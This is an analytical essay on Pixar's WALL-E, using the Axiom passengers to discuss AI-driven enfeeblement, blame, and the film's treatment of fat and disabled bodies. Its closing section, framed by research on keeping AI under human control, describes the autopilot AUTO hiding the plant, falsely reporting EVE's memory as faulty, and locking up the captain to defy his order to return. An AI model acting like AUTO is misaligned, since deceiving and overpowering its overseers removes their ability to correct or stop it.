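# WALL-E's Axiom passengers, the AUTO autopilot and the idea that AI could enfeeble people

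## What happens to the humans aboard the Axiom?

*WALL-E* is a Pixar animated science fiction film directed by Andrew Stanton, who wrote the screenplay with Jim Reardon. Its hero is a small robot who cleans up a deserted Earth, but much of the film is about the people who left. They and their descendants have lived for 700 years on the Axiom, a starship where robots do the work and an autopilot steers. Some writers on AI risk, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, use the ship to illustrate enfeeblement, the loss of human abilities and self-government through growing dependence on machines. On this reading, the film is a warning that machines could harm people by being helpful. Because the film is fiction, claims about real AI systems need separate evidence, but the reading's claims about the film can easily be checked against the story.

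The film opened in the United States on 27 June 2008 and earned about $532 million worldwide. It won the Academy Award for Best Animated Feature, and the Library of Congress (2021) later added it to the National Film Registry, a list of American films selected for preservation.

### A five-year cruise

By the start of the twenty-second century, a single corporation, Buy n Large, runs more or less everything on Earth. According to Typeset in the Future's *WALL·E*, a study of the film's lettering and design, the company began as a merger between a frozen yogurt maker and a firm that sold suits to large men, and came to own every company and government in the world. Its customers' rubbish has buried the cities. Buy n Large sends people into space on a fleet of luxury liners for what is supposed to be a five-year cruise, while trash-compacting robots called WALL-E units clean up the planet.

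The Axiom is Buy n Large's flagship. A billboard that still lights up in the empty city advertises the ship's round-the-clock service from an automated crew and its hoverchairs, which make walking unnecessary. So Buy n Large openly sold the passengers' dependence on machines as the ship's attraction.

The cleanup fails, and the ship stays in space. When the film begins, in 2805, nobody aboard has ever seen Earth, and one WALL-E unit still works there, repairing himself with parts from the broken ones. He finds a seedling inside an old refrigerator. Soon afterwards, a ship from the Axiom drops off EVE, a probe sent to look for plant life. WALL-E falls in love with her and shows her the seedling. She locks it inside her chest and shuts down until the ship returns to collect her. He clings to the hull and travels with her to the Axiom.

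### A passenger's day

The first living human WALL-E meets is a man, round and soft like an enormous baby, reclining in a floating chair that steers itself along a lit line on the floor. He is talking to a friend on a screen a few inches from his face. The friend is floating in the next chair, but neither man notices because their headrests block the view to the side. The man suggests a round of virtual golf. The friend objects that they did that yesterday, and neither can think of anything better.

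Thousands of people live this way. Typeset in the Future finds a dedicated robot for every menial task, including a chef, a masseur, a beautician, and a typist that only presses keys when somebody approaches the captain's lift. Tennis and golf have their own robots too. Meals come in cups, and a drink robot puts a fresh one into any open hand. At the pool, a passenger who wants shade claps, and a robot umbrella opens. When the ship's computer announces that blue is the new red, passengers press a button and their red jumpsuits turn blue. The sky is a giant screen with the company's logo on the sun. People still shop, though nobody seems to earn anything, and Typeset in the Future finds no explanation for how the ship's economy has kept going for seven centuries. On Pixar's site, production designer Ralph Eggleston describes the ship as a sterile place where passengers don't have to think.

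Passengers are inactive from early childhood. In the nursery, toddlers sit motionless in floating rings and watch an alphabet lesson in which A stands for Axiom, their home, and B for Buy n Large, their very best friend. This matters for the enfeeblement reading because an adult passenger who cannot walk probably never could, and neither could his parents. The population lost the ability over many generations, so no single passenger would remember it happening.

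Two passengers break out of the routine, both by accident. John mistakes WALL-E for a drink robot, leans too far out of his chair to hand over an empty cup, and falls. He cannot get up. Steward robots divert traffic around him and tell him to stay still until help arrives, and the other passengers glide past without looking, until WALL-E pushes him back into his seat. Mary is complaining to a friend about her virtual dates when WALL-E, trying to squeeze past, breaks her headrest and knocks out her screen. She looks around as if for the first time and remarks that she hadn't known the ship had a pool. Later she turns off John's screen so that he can see WALL-E and EVE flying among the stars, and their hands touch on an armrest. The two end up splashing in the pool while a lifeguard robot scolds them.

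Pixar's character notes describe the pair as settled in pampered luxury until WALL-E's arrival makes each realize the other exists. Neither decides to look up, and it isn't clear that either would have if the equipment had kept working.

### The captain and his autopilot

The Axiom has a human captain, but its autopilot, AUTO, runs the ship. AUTO is a robot shaped like a ship's wheel, with a single red eye, and it slides along rails in the ceiling of the bridge. In Pixar's description, the captain checks and rechecks the ship's status. Portraits of his predecessors hang in his cabin, each captain heavier than the one before, and AUTO appears in the background of every portrait.

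Robots massage, comb and dress the captain while he is half asleep, and his chair carries him to the bridge. He asks for a report on the reactor, the passenger count, the jacuzzi and so on, and the computer replies "unchanged" to each item. Then he notices that it is 12:30 and he has missed the morning announcements, which he calls the one thing he gets to do on the ship. He uses a dial to wind the artificial sun back to morning, and all over the Axiom, lunch cups turn into breakfast cups. He can change the time of day for everybody aboard, but he has no idea where the ship is going or why. He tells the passengers that it is day 255,642 (just short of 700 years) and starts to say how proud their ancestors would be, but trails off when he realizes that everyone is still doing what the ancestors did.

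The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *WALL-E* calls the captain a figurehead, which is fair, but it mistakenly credits Sigourney Weaver as the voice of AUTO. The cast list in Criterion's *WALL·E*, a home-video edition of the film, credits AUTO's voice to MacInTalk, Apple's text-to-speech program. Weaver voices the ship's computer, a separate machine that answers the captain's questions and never opposes him. A reader who confuses the two will miss that one machine helps the captain educate himself while the other tries to stop him.

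### The fight over the plant

After EVE's discovery, the chief executive of Buy n Large tells the captain in a recorded message to put the plant into a device called the holo-detector, which will make the Axiom fly back to Earth by itself. The idea makes the captain nervous. When the plant turns out to be missing from EVE's chest, he sends her for repair as defective and is privately relieved that life can go back to normal. In fact, AUTO's assistant, a small robot called GO-4, has taken the plant and tries to destroy it in an escape pod, but WALL-E gets it out in time.

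A clump of dirt that WALL-E left in the captain's palm when they shook hands changes the captain's mind. He asks the computer to analyse it, then to define "Earth", then "sea", and by nightfall he is learning about farms and square dancing. AUTO comes down, switches off the screen and wishes him good night. The captain waits for the hatch to close, then whispers to the computer to carry on. When EVE brings him the recovered plant, he plays back her recordings of Earth and sees a wasteland instead of the blue sky and grass he expected. He is briefly crushed, but while watering the plant he concludes that the planet needs looking after and that the people have to go back.

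AUTO refuses, citing Directive A113, a secret 2110 order in which the chief executive told the autopilots not to return to Earth. The captain orders AUTO to go home anyway. AUTO has GO-4 seize the plant, disables WALL-E with an electric shock, drops WALL-E and EVE down a garbage chute and locks the captain in his cabin.

The captain tears open a console and crosses the wires to send a message to EVE and WALL-E, who have escaped from the garbage depot. He then lures AUTO into his cabin by posing in front of a projected image of the plant, grabs the wheel and is dragged up to the bridge, where he switches on the holo-detector. AUTO tips the ship sideways in the struggle. Passengers slide out of their chairs and grab one another, and John and Mary catch the falling toddlers. WALL-E wedges himself into the holo-detector to keep it from closing, and it crushes him. The captain sees this, gets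 to his feet, pulls himself along a railing and flips AUTO's switch to manual. Humans and robots pass the plant from hand to hand up to EVE, and the ship jumps to Earth.

EVE rebuilds WALL-E, who seems to have lost his memory until she takes his hand. The passengers totter into the sunlight, and the captain begins teaching children to farm. The end credits continue the story in drawings of the passengers restoring the planet, in styles that move from cave painting to the swirls of Van Gogh, according to Time (2012). Jim Capobianco, who directed the sequence, told Art of the Title, a publication about film credits, that its main purpose was to finish the story and make clear that the humans would survive. The robots stay and help, so the recovery does not require giving up machines.

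### Three losses

The passengers "have stopped doing anything for themselves," according to *WALL·E (2008)*, a plot summary on Sci-fi interfaces, a site about interface design. That description covers at least three losses: bodily capacity, knowledge and skill, and the power to govern. These losses need not occur together. A population could be fit and well educated and still have no means of overruling the system that runs its affairs, and many frail people have governed countries.

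John's fall is the clearest case of bodily loss, but the film gives two possible causes. One is the passengers' reliance on their chairs. The other is microgravity, since the chief executive's recorded message warns that it causes slight bone loss and recommends a few laps of the jogging track. The chairs seem the better explanation, because John drops to the floor just as he would on Earth, so the ship must have something close to normal gravity. Still, anyone who cites the passengers' bodies as a result of automation is choosing one of the film's two explanations over the other.

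The scene with the manual shows how little knowledge and skill the captain has. When a book of instructions for the return slides out of the console, the captain, who has evidently never handled one, takes "manual" for a name and orders "Manuel" to relay instructions. AUTO has to open the cover for him. Even after landing, he promises the children that they will grow pizza plants. Yet on the night he first sees the manual, he also rewires a console and outwits the autopilot with a projected picture. I would call him ignorant rather than stupid, and the film gives little support to the idea that the passengers' minds have decayed. Nobody has ever needed the captain to know anything, and once he has a reason to learn, he learns far faster than a real population could count on.

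The humans' loss of the power to govern is clearest when the captain gives AUTO a direct order and AUTO locks him up. An earlier scene on the bridge shows that his consent was already a formality. The procedure for retrieving the plant requires his voice authorization, and when he says "Uh", the computer accepts it.

AUTO received its order to take control in 2110, five years after the launch date given by Typeset in the Future. Most of the people aboard then had boarded on Earth and could presumably walk, read and open a book. On the film's chronology, the passengers lost control of the ship before they lost their strength or their knowledge. Weakness may have made it harder to take control back, but it cannot explain how AUTO gained control.

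The ordinary passengers have even less say than the captain. When he switches on the holo-detector, the chairs carry everyone to the main deck, even those who were asleep, and the crowd watches the fight for the bridge on giant screens as if it were a sporting event. They cheer when he stands up, and they help pass the plant along. But the captain makes the decision to go back to Earth, and no one asks the passengers whether they want to go.

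## How did Pixar arrive at these passengers, and what did it mean by them?

Pixar came up with its lonely robot in 1994 but took about another decade to decide what had happened to the people. Near the end of work on *Toy Story*, Stanton met John Lasseter, Pete Docter and Joe Ranft for lunch to think up the studio's next films. In Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall?E’* (2008), an interview that Disney supplied, Stanton recalls a question that came out of the lunch: "what if mankind left Earth and somebody forgot to turn the last robot off?" He thought a machine doing the same useless job forever was the saddest character he had ever heard of. He and Docter spent two months of 1995 on the idea under the title *Trash Planet*, then shelved it. Docter left to direct *Monsters, Inc.*, and Stanton returned to the robot in 2002 while finishing *Finding Nemo*.

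Stanton then worked backwards from the robot to the humans, which he calls "reverse engineering" in Groucho Reviews' *Andrew Stanton* (2008). He wanted a lowly janitor who would find clues about human life in what people had thrown away, so he needed a great deal of rubbish, and therefore people who bought too much. He explains in CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton* that trash also lets even a small child see at once, without dialogue, why everybody left. Buy n Large therefore began as the solution to a plotting problem, but Stanton came to think it suited his theme too, because shopping, he told Groucho Reviews, is one of the things we do to "distract ourselves from truly living".

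### The Gels

In an early draft, the beings aboard the Axiom were green, see-through, boneless and legless, like lumps of Jell-O, and not recognizably people. Stanton called them Gels. They spoke a gibberish language and had a royal family, which held a dance in a castle on a lake at the back of the ship. They were also cruel, and WALL-E's arrival set off a robot rebellion against them, like the Roman slave revolt in the 1960 film *Spartacus*.

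The audience would have learned only at the end that the Gels were descended from humans. The Gels would have been just as surprised, since, as Stanton told CinemaBlend, "they didn't even know they were humans anymore". Seibold (2026) notes in *Pixar's Original WALL-E Ending Would Have Echoed Another Sci-Fi Classic* that Stanton compared this to *Planet of the Apes* (1968), in which an astronaut stranded on a strange planet discovers that it is Earth.

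This draft would make a poor parable about AI enfeebling people. The robots were an underclass with a grievance, and viewers would presumably have wanted them to win. The humans had degenerated, but Stanton attributed this to their long stay in space and used it mainly to set up a twist.

Stanton told Movie Mom that he rethought the humans about a year and a half in, because the invented language had become a burden on the audience and the Gels were too bizarre for anyone to care about. Pixar's artists gradually gave the Gels noses and ears so that viewers would recognize them, then fingers, legs and clothes, until they resembled giant fetuses. The passengers in the finished film therefore began as blobs that the artists made more human, not as a caricature of modern Americans.

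### The advice on weightlessness

The blobs had a loose scientific source. According to UCI News' *‘WALL-E' and the professor*, the producers telephoned a biologist at the University of California, Irvine, in the autumn of 2005, and he referred them to his colleague James Hicks, who studies the hearts and lungs of air-breathing vertebrates, including alligators. Hicks lectured the crew for more than two hours on what long weightlessness does to the body. He said the producers wanted someone knowledgeable who could simplify the subject, not necessarily the leading expert.

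Hicks's subject was disuse atrophy, the wasting of bone and muscle that no longer have to carry a load. He put the loss at 1% of bone density per month and 2% of muscle mass per week. He told the university that if those rates were extrapolated over 700 years, people would "look like blobs."

This is hard to fit into Stanton's chronology. He had been writing since 2002, and Lasseter and Steve Jobs had approved the project after seeing a late-2003 reel of the first twenty minutes. Either the Gels lasted longer than a year and a half or Stanton was counting from a later start. He also remembers the adviser imprecisely, calling him John Hicks and describing him as an adviser to NASA.

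Hicks's figure for bone is sound, since NASA gives a loss of 1 to 1.5% a month for astronauts' weight-bearing bones. His figure for muscle, 2% a week, is too high for crews who exercise. At that rate, an astronaut would lose about 40% of their muscle in six months. The physiologist Scott Trappe and his colleagues examined nine crew members after about six months on the International Space Station and found that their calf muscles had shrunk by 13%, though the muscles' peak power had fallen by about a third.

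The extrapolation is much weaker than the figures. If the losses continued in a straight line, a passenger would run out of muscle in just under a year and out of bone in a little over eight years. Nobody could survive that, so the losses would have to level off. They also wouldn't build up over the 700 years, because children don't inherit their parents' wasted muscles. Disuse could explain why any one passenger is weak, but not the decline over centuries that the portraits of ever-heavier captains suggest.

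Stanton explained the longer-run changes by neoteny, the persistence of juvenile features in adults, which he had heard about from Peter Gabriel, the musician who co-wrote the closing song. He took it to mean that nature stops growing body parts that nobody needs. But disuse alone doesn't remove a trait from a population, and 700 years is only about 28 generations, very little time for such a large change.

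Hicks also noticed the ship's gravity when he saw the finished film, and supposed that the Axiom had a device to produce it. Disney and Pixar later asked him to answer complaints that the film ridiculed fat people, and he attributed the passengers' limbs and weight to "not being able to move around". He was defending a client, but his explanation had shifted from weightlessness to inactivity, the cause that the enfeeblement reading depends on.

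Pixar exaggerated the recovery as well as the decline. Stanton told CinemaBlend that astronauts don't get lost bone back, yet the captain stands up at his first serious attempt and the passengers walk out onto Earth soon afterwards. People who had spent their whole lives in chairs would probably need months of help to do that, and some might never manage it.

### Babies on a cruise

Stanton turned the blobs into what he calls "big babies" because babies learn to stand. He told Movie Mom that he fell in love with the step from infant to toddler as a way of showing humanity starting over. The animators studied babies and sea lions, and copied the texture of baby fat because it is tighter than an adult's. Pixar filmed a real actor, Fred Willard, as the chief executive of Buy n Large. Eggleston, the production designer, thought that if the earlier humans had also been slightly caricatured cartoons,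 the audience would not have grasped how serious the later decline was.

Pixar based the ship on places that people pay to visit. Its designers studied the Disney Cruise Line and went to Las Vegas, where they learned about artificial lighting. Stanton wanted the interior to resemble Shanghai and Dubai. Eggleston drew on NASA paintings from the 1960s and on the original concept art for Tomorrowland, Disneyland's display of the future, which Stanton said he and his colleagues missed. The Axiom was therefore partly made from things its designers were fond of. Stanton told Christianity Today that he was following the logic of "a perpetual vacation with no real purpose in life", so the ship had to look appealing enough for people to stay for 700 years.

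Pixar made a similar correction to the captain. In an earlier version, he wore his hat upside down until he was about to challenge AUTO. In the finished film, the hat sits loosely on his head, and he tightens it when he takes command. Stanton wanted a man who had never been challenged, and he thought a stupid captain would have lost the audience's sympathy. That fits how quickly the captain learns once he has a reason to.

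### What Stanton says the film is about

Stanton sums up *WALL-E* as "irrational love defeats life's programming". He said this in several interviews around the film's release and repeated it to David Perell in 2026, in the *Andrew Stanton* episode of the podcast *How I Write*.

The programming in that sentence applies to people as well as robots. WALL-E and EVE each come to put the other before the job. In people, the programming is habit, which Stanton says in Awards Daily's *The Darker Side of Things* (2009) can stop a person from forming a relationship or taking one further. He told CinemaBlend that people use their routines, knowingly or not, "to avoid doing the messy part of having relationships with other people", and gave the example of a roomful of people on their phones. The film shows this literally with two men on the Axiom who float side by side and talk through screens.

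Stanton has also said that by taking away the effort of work, the robots take away people's need to put effort into relationships. This is close to the enfeeblement reading, because he blames the help itself for the harm. But he is concerned about people no longer paying attention to one another, and says little about lost skills and less about who governs the ship. He told Christianity Today that he wanted to show people so absorbed in distractions that they had lost touch with whoever was right next to them.

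The same interviewer suggested that the film was about fat, lazy American consumers who didn't care about the environment. Stanton replied, "That's your interpretation, but that's not where I was coming from." He told Movie Mom that he had no environmental or obesity agenda. That denial is limited, because in the same interview he agreed that he had chosen "retail therapy" and electronics to stand for the habits that keep people apart, though he thought other habits would have served equally well.

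The 2008 interviews warrant some caution because they were publicity for an expensive family film, and Stanton, its director, had little to gain by criticizing the audience's consumerism. But his account of the theme has stayed the same for 18 years, which suggests that he means it. He also told CinemaBlend that he doesn't start with a theme but notices it around halfway through. A film made that way can easily contain an unplanned warning about dependence on machines.

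### The viewers who expected the passengers to die

After a test screening, Stanton concluded that half the audience thought the humans couldn't cope on Earth and would die out after the film ended. Pixar hadn't meant viewers to take the passengers' weakness so seriously, and it responded with Capobianco's end-credits sequence.

Stanton does not usually defer to test audiences. He told Perell that he trusts how people react during a screening more than what they say afterwards, and that the discussions are mostly useful for finding out what wasn't clear, such as a character's name. He evidently decided that he also needed to make clear that the human race survives.

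The doubters' reaction was understandable. They had watched people who could barely stand, and who had never grown any food, step out into a wasteland with one seedling. Given the passengers' physical condition, the doubters' forecast was arguably better than the film's. Before the film was released, they had found a darker version of the enfeeblement reading, in which people don't regain their lost abilities in time. Pixar added several minutes of animation to rule it out.

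### Stanton on AI

Stanton has spoken about AI more recently, but without connecting it to the Axiom. When Perell asked how AI would change animation and storytelling, Stanton called it a "quite scary and impressive tool" and compared it to fire, which people have to learn to use without burning themselves. He also said he had no interest in talking to anything but another person. That is close in spirit to his 2008 remarks about phones, but he was discussing how artists work and said nothing about machines making people helpless.

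Andrew Stanton had another obvious chance to raise the subject in early 2026, while promoting *In the Blink of an Eye*, a film with a storyline set in the 25th century. But in CinemaBlend's *Andrew Stanton Told Me How WALL-E Influenced In The Blink Of An Eye*, he says he thought of *WALL-E* when making the scenes with Neanderthals, which the audience would have to follow without understanding a word of the language.

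*Toy Story 5*, which Stanton co-wrote and directed, comes closer. In it, a tablet called Lilypad draws a young girl away from her toys. In El Universal's *Toy Story, la revancha del aburrimiento*, Stanton says that as a boy he would have watched television day and night if allowed. His parents made him go outside, where he got bored and had to use his imagination, which he credits with his career. His story is a small theory of enfeeblement, in which he developed an ability because his parents withheld a comfort. He concludes only that people need to find a balance in how they use technology. A reviewer in WNYC's *'Toy Story 5' surges into the digital age* links the new film to *WALL-E*'s mockery of screen time, but the comparison is the reviewer's own.

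### How much of the warning Pixar intended

Pixar intended much of what the passengers suggest about enfeeblement. Stanton, the director, told CinemaBlend when the film was released that their condition would set in once "technology made it that easy to never get up", and that his living-room remote control was already having something of that effect on him. The cruise-ship setting, the infant bodies and the unchallenged captain all follow from the idea that convenience enfeebles people.

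There is much less evidence that Stanton meant to warn about people losing control of their affairs to a machine. He described the humans to Christianity Today as "victims of this system" who needed to stand on their own two feet, but by "system" he meant the endless vacation. AUTO, the character who takes control away from them, is a deliberate homage to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Stanton also had two other robots wake the passengers up, and he said these robots cared more about living and loving than humanity did. Writers on AI risk can fairly cite him on what comfort does to people, but the forecast about AI is their own.

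## Whom does the film blame, and is its picture of fat bodies fair?

Stanton called the passengers victims of a system. Rod Dreher, a conservative columnist who loved the film, thought it showed people doing the damage to themselves. Scenes in the film support both readings, because the passengers, their machines and Buy n Large all contribute to what happens, and nobody on the Axiom tries to work out who is responsible.

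### People who did it to themselves

The passengers look guilty mainly because so little stops them from leaving their chairs. John and Mary get into the pool once they notice it, and the two men bored with virtual golf have a whole ship to explore.

Dreher made this case in 2008, on his blog and in a column that the Sun Journal printed. He called the film an Aristotelian critique of modern life. Aristotle held that people flourish by exercising the capacities that make them human, so a person who gets everything he wants but never uses those capacities is living badly. In Dreher's account, humanity came to see technology as a way to escape work and struggle, and the passengers organized their society around satisfying individual desires, making themselves redundant rather than being pushed aside by the robots. *Wall-E And The Endgame Of Modernity* (Sullivan, 2008) quotes a passage from the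 blog post in which Dreher argues that the love of comfort is weakening people's souls and bodies and leading them to sell their birthright of political freedom. "Nobody is doing this to us; we're doing it to ourselves," he writes.

Dreher took the film's lesson to be that technology should help people flourish by developing their true nature, and he denied that the film was Luddite. His column calls technology the film's "ambiguous villain" because it fed the consumption that ruined Earth but also produced the ship in which people escaped. He also noted that machines free the humans from their enslavement to machines. His remedy is for people to become conscious of what their way of life is doing to them and choose to resist. A column in the Butler Eagle draws a similar moral from Adam Smith and names self-command as one of the virtues the film celebrates.

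This is close to the enfeeblement reading, and it covers self-government, which Stanton's remarks mostly leave out. But it fits the audience better than the passengers. Dreher's "we" refers to people of 2008, who knew of other ways to live. The passengers know of none. Dreher himself writes that they have no memory of the past and that their tragedy is being unaware of their predicament. People can hardly choose to resist a condition they don't know they are in. Their condition was also partly imposed on them, since the chief executive's secret order cancelled the return trip his company had promised their ancestors.

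### Chairs that help only the people who stay in them

The machines do much to keep the passengers unaware. Headrests block their view of one another, steward robots tell John to lie still, and AUTO switches off the captain's lesson about Earth.

The hoverchair shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Sci-fi Interfaces' *The Hover Chair* (2014) notes that an old billboard shows an elderly relative using the chair to join the rest of the family. In other glimpses of the past, a few people relax in chairs among more active passengers. By 2805, every adult has one and the toddlers have their own version. The site concludes that Buy n Large made comfort an easy choice that was extremely difficult to undo.

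When John falls out of his chair, it shuts down, which cuts him off from the ship, and it can't lift him. The steward robots don't lift him either, although robots of the same kind use beams to hold things elsewhere on the ship, so the obstacle is their programming. Sci-fi Interfaces suggests that they are waiting for a specialized medical robot. That would make sense if the chairs were meant for frail passengers, but it is a poor way to treat a man who has only slipped. The ship's only procedure for a fallen passenger is to keep him still, so John doesn't learn how to get up.

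None of these robots wishes the passengers harm. The stewards follow their programming, and even AUTO, who uses force, is carrying out an order. Any blame for the machines' actions therefore falls on whoever built and instructed them.

### The company behind the ship

Buy n Large sold people the goods that became the rubbish, designed the ship, wrote the nursery's alphabet lesson and secretly told the autopilots not to return to Earth. In *The Cultural Politics of Youth, Health and Lifestyle*, a doctoral thesis in cultural studies, Stoneman (2012) therefore gives the corporation a central role. He argues that the film uses the passengers' bodies to show what people learn from living in a wholly corporate and technological environment. On this view, a passenger who stares at advertisements all day has learned the only way of life available.

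*Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* (2013), an essay in the journal *The Scholar & Feminist Online*, connects the film with research on "obesogenic" environments, which make people more likely to gain weight. A neighbourhood might have many fast-food restaurants but no grocery store or safe park. Its residents still make choices, but only from what is available. The Axiom is an extreme case because every meal there comes in a cup.

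Buy n Large is both the government and the store, so critics could blame whichever they already distrusted. The Christian site Crosswalk saw a liberal vision of the future come true, in which government merges with business and produces gluttonous citizens who depend on the state. Dreher wrote of a "corporate welfare state". Stolyarov (2008) saw only propaganda against capitalism and technology in the film, as he argued in *WALL-E, economic ignorance, and the war on modernity*.

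The company deserves most of the blame for the passengers' captivity, because its chief executive knew about the order and they did not. The people who boarded agreed to be waited on for five years, and nobody asked them about staying for 700. Their descendants never agreed to any of it and, as CBHD's *Celebrating WALL-E's 10th Birthday* observes, are unaware of any other existence. It is fairer to blame them for a lack of curiosity. The captain, for example, can ask his computer anything about Earth, but he doesn't until he finds dirt on his hand.

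### Fatness as a sign of failure

The film shows the damage to the passengers by making them fat. In Slate's *Fat-E* (2008), Daniel Engber objected that the film treats a fat body as the symbol of a bloated culture, which works only for viewers who already believe that fat people are weak-willed, lazy and stupid. The passengers fit that stereotype closely. They never exercise, they drink cupcakes from a cup, they thrash about like babies when they fall and they can barely read. Engber imagines a fat woman leaving the cinema while others in the audience look at her as a warning, or as part of the problem.

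He also rejected the link between fatness and ecological ruin. He pointed out that obesity is most common among the poorest Americans, who consume less than the thin elite. The film's history supports him. The people who buried the Earth in rubbish were of ordinary build, judging by the chief executive and the active passengers in the old advertisements, and their descendants grew fat after leaving the planet.

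Stoneman still finds the link in the film's images. When the ship tips over, the passengers slide into a heap that reminds him of the towers of compacted rubbish on Earth, and he concludes that the film equates fat with waste. The resemblance is noticeable once he has pointed it out. But he describes the bodies as limp and undifferentiated, which doesn't fit John and Mary, who reach out to catch the falling toddlers in the same scene.

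Engber's science is less convincing than his criticism. He wrote that DNA can explain as much as 80% of the variation in human body weight, so it may not matter much whether someone eats salad or rides a bicycle. Grist replied that the figure holds only among people living in the same environment. Heritability measures how far genes account for the differences within a population, but it doesn't explain why the population's average is high or low. Height is similarly heritable, as Engber himself noted, yet average height has risen in many countries as children's diets improved. On the Axiom, where everybody has the same chair and the same meals, genes might explain nearly all the differences in weight between passengers even if life on the ship had made all of them fat.

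So it is reasonable for a film to depict surroundings that make a whole population fat. Engber's moral point still holds after this correction, because we would still be unable to infer anything about a person's will or intelligence from their weight.

Blaming Buy n Large is kinder to the passengers, but it still treats their bodies as proof that something has gone wrong. Engber thought it condescending to portray fat people as overgrown babies duped by a corporation. Stoneman, drawing on the scholar Kathleen LeBesco, warns that explanations based on the environment can clear fat people of having chosen badly without removing the suspicion that they are at fault. *Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* likens the film's outlook to Mayor Michael Bloomberg's attempt to ban large sodas in New York City, which it describes as an effort to save fat people from themselves.

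### The chair as a sign of decline

The hoverchairs raise a separate objection. For someone who can't walk, a chair that goes anywhere is a means of independence, and the billboard with the elderly relative presents it that way. By 2805, the same chair symbolizes everyone's decline, and the high point of humanity's recovery is the moment the captain stands up. A viewer could easily conclude that people who use mobility aids live lesser lives until they can do without them.

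Holcomb and Latham-Mintus (2022), in *Disney and Disability*, found a similar pattern in 20 Disney and Pixar films released between 2008 and 2018. *WALL-E* was not in their sample, so the study shows only how other films from the same studios treat disability. Twelve of the films used disability to mark a character as evil or old, often with a cane, a walker or a wheelchair. Only three showed it as ordinary or as a positive difference. In *Up* (2009), the elderly Carl stops using a walking aid after he befriends a boy. In *Coco* (2017), Mama Coco no longer has her wheelchair when she reaches the Land of the Dead, which Holcomb and Latham-Mintus take to imply that disability is undesirable and something to leave behind. They did not count obesity as a disability, but they noticed that films often ridicule fat characters.

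*WALL-E* would be less open to this objection if it distinguished more clearly between helping people and controlling them. The user of an ordinary wheelchair decides where it goes. The Axiom's chairs follow lines on the floor, hold a screen in front of the passenger's face and carry everyone to the main deck without their consent. Those features take away the passengers' control. Sitting doesn't, since Franklin Roosevelt governed the United States for 12 years without being able to walk unaided.

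Sci-fi Interfaces proposes a better chair that could hold its passenger upright, like a chariot, so that people who can't stand could still play tennis. It could also turn and pick up anyone who fell. The passengers would depend on it as much as on the film's chairs, but they could do far more with it. So depending on a machine doesn't by itself show that people are enfeebled. It also matters what the machine lets them do and who decides where it goes.

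### How far the film can answer

The chief executive's warning about microgravity gives the film a partial defence. If space wasted the passengers' bodies, they aren't to blame for their weakness. But the ship has gravity, which weakens that explanation, and bone loss wouldn't make anyone fat. Even a sound medical explanation wouldn't answer Engber's complaint, which is about what the passengers' fatness stands for rather than what caused it.

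The film's affection for the passengers is a stronger defense. No character mocks them for their size, John and Mary get a tender romance, and the crowd helps pass the plant to EVE. This is good evidence against the view that Pixar despised the passengers, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of condescension, because Engber's objections include the babyish looks that were supposed to make them lovable. Affection can also come with pity, which Holcomb and Latham-Mintus list among the traditional ways of portraying disabled people.

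The captain is the best evidence against Engber. He is as fat as anyone aboard, yet he outwits AUTO and takes back the ship without having to lose weight first. If the filmmakers believed fat people were stupid and weak-willed, they would hardly have given him that part. Engber is right that the early scenes on the Axiom use a stereotype as shorthand, but in his essay he doesn't account for how far the captain departs from it.

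The same heroism makes the disability objection harder to answer. The film treats the captain's standing up as his triumph and sets his showdown with AUTO to the fanfare from *2001*. Holcomb and Latham-Mintus call portrayals that celebrate a disabled character for overcoming a disability "supercrip", and the scene comes close to that. This was unnecessary, because the captain had already outwitted AUTO before he stood up.

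### Fit passengers would be just as captive

The picture of soft bodies in loungers suggests that enfeeblement is each passenger's own fault and that each could fix it by getting up. Within the story, getting up would have achieved very little. If a passenger in 2500 had taken the chief executive's advice about the jogging track, given up her chair and persuaded her neighbours to do the same, they would have been stronger and perhaps happier. But they would still have known nothing about Directive A113, and AUTO would still have kept them from going home. Self-discipline couldn't change the ship's course, because for 695 years the passengers didn't control it.

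Individual choices still mattered. The first passengers could have kept walking, and one man's curiosity eventually freed the ship. But the toddlers in the nursery have a floating ring, a screen and the company's alphabet before they are old enough to choose anything. If enfeeblement works as it does on the Axiom, adult laziness can't explain it, because it starts in early childhood. It would be more useful to ask who designed the service, who can change it, and whether anyone has told the people who live with it how it works.

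Writers who want to illustrate enfeeblement also have better scenes than the rows of loungers. One is the captain's "Uh" on the bridge, which shows how little his consent matters, for reasons unrelated to his weight.

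## Why does AUTO refuse to return to Earth?

AUTO refuses because it has an order from 2110 and gives no weight to anything that has happened since. It never claims that Earth is still poisonous. When the captain shows it a living plant as proof that the order is outdated, AUTO calls the plant irrelevant. Researchers who study how to keep AI under human control have a fairly exact account of why a machine might behave like this. They also have a simple mathematical model of what would lead it to let a human approve, change or stop its actions, but the model has an awkward consequence for people in the passengers' condition.

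### What the recording orders

Directive A113 takes its number from a classroom at the California Institute of the Arts where several Pixar animators had studied. A final draft of the screenplay, available online as *wall e script*, gives the full message. The chief executive, wearing an emergency oxygen vest, tells the autopilots that the cleanup has failed and that rising toxicity has made life on Earth unsustainable. He cancels Operation Recolonize, the plan to bring everyone home, and says it will be easier to keep people in space than to try to fix the problem. He orders the autopilots to go to full autopilot, "Take control of everything!" and not to return to Earth. He repeats the order not to return, then puts on a gas mask and runs.

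In the recording, the chief executive tells the autopilots to take control, so a summary that mentions only the ban on returning makes AUTO look more rebellious than it is. The order also came from the highest authority on Earth, since the chief executive's company governed the planet and an adviser in the scene addresses him as "Mr. President".

The message has no end date, no instructions for what to do if Earth recovers and no mention of who may cancel it. It also contains nothing about lying to captains, destroying plants or using force. The file is labeled for autopilots only, which is at most an instruction to keep it secret.

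Buy n Large cancelled the return to Earth but left the equipment for it in place. The Axiom still sends probes to Earth every year to look for plants, and the holo-detector can still start the return trip if it receives one. AUTO has to keep the ship away from Earth, and the simplest way to do that is to make sure that no plant reaches the holo-detector.

### How AUTO carries out the order

When AUTO notices the light on EVE's chest that signals a plant, it goes still, "A113" flashes on its lens, and it exchanges electronic signals with GO-4 before waking the captain. It then tells him, correctly, that a probe has come back positive. By the time he has worked through the retrieval procedure, the plant is gone. AUTO scans EVE and correctly announces that she contains no specimen, but it also falsely claims that her memory is faulty.

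AUTO uses force only after this deception fails. When EVE brings the plant again, the captain tells AUTO to start the holo-detector. AUTO replies that this isn't necessary and offers to take the plant. Then it insists, blocks his way to the lift, and says that they cannot go home and that the reason is classified. The captain orders it to explain. After a pause, AUTO obeys and plays him the recording.

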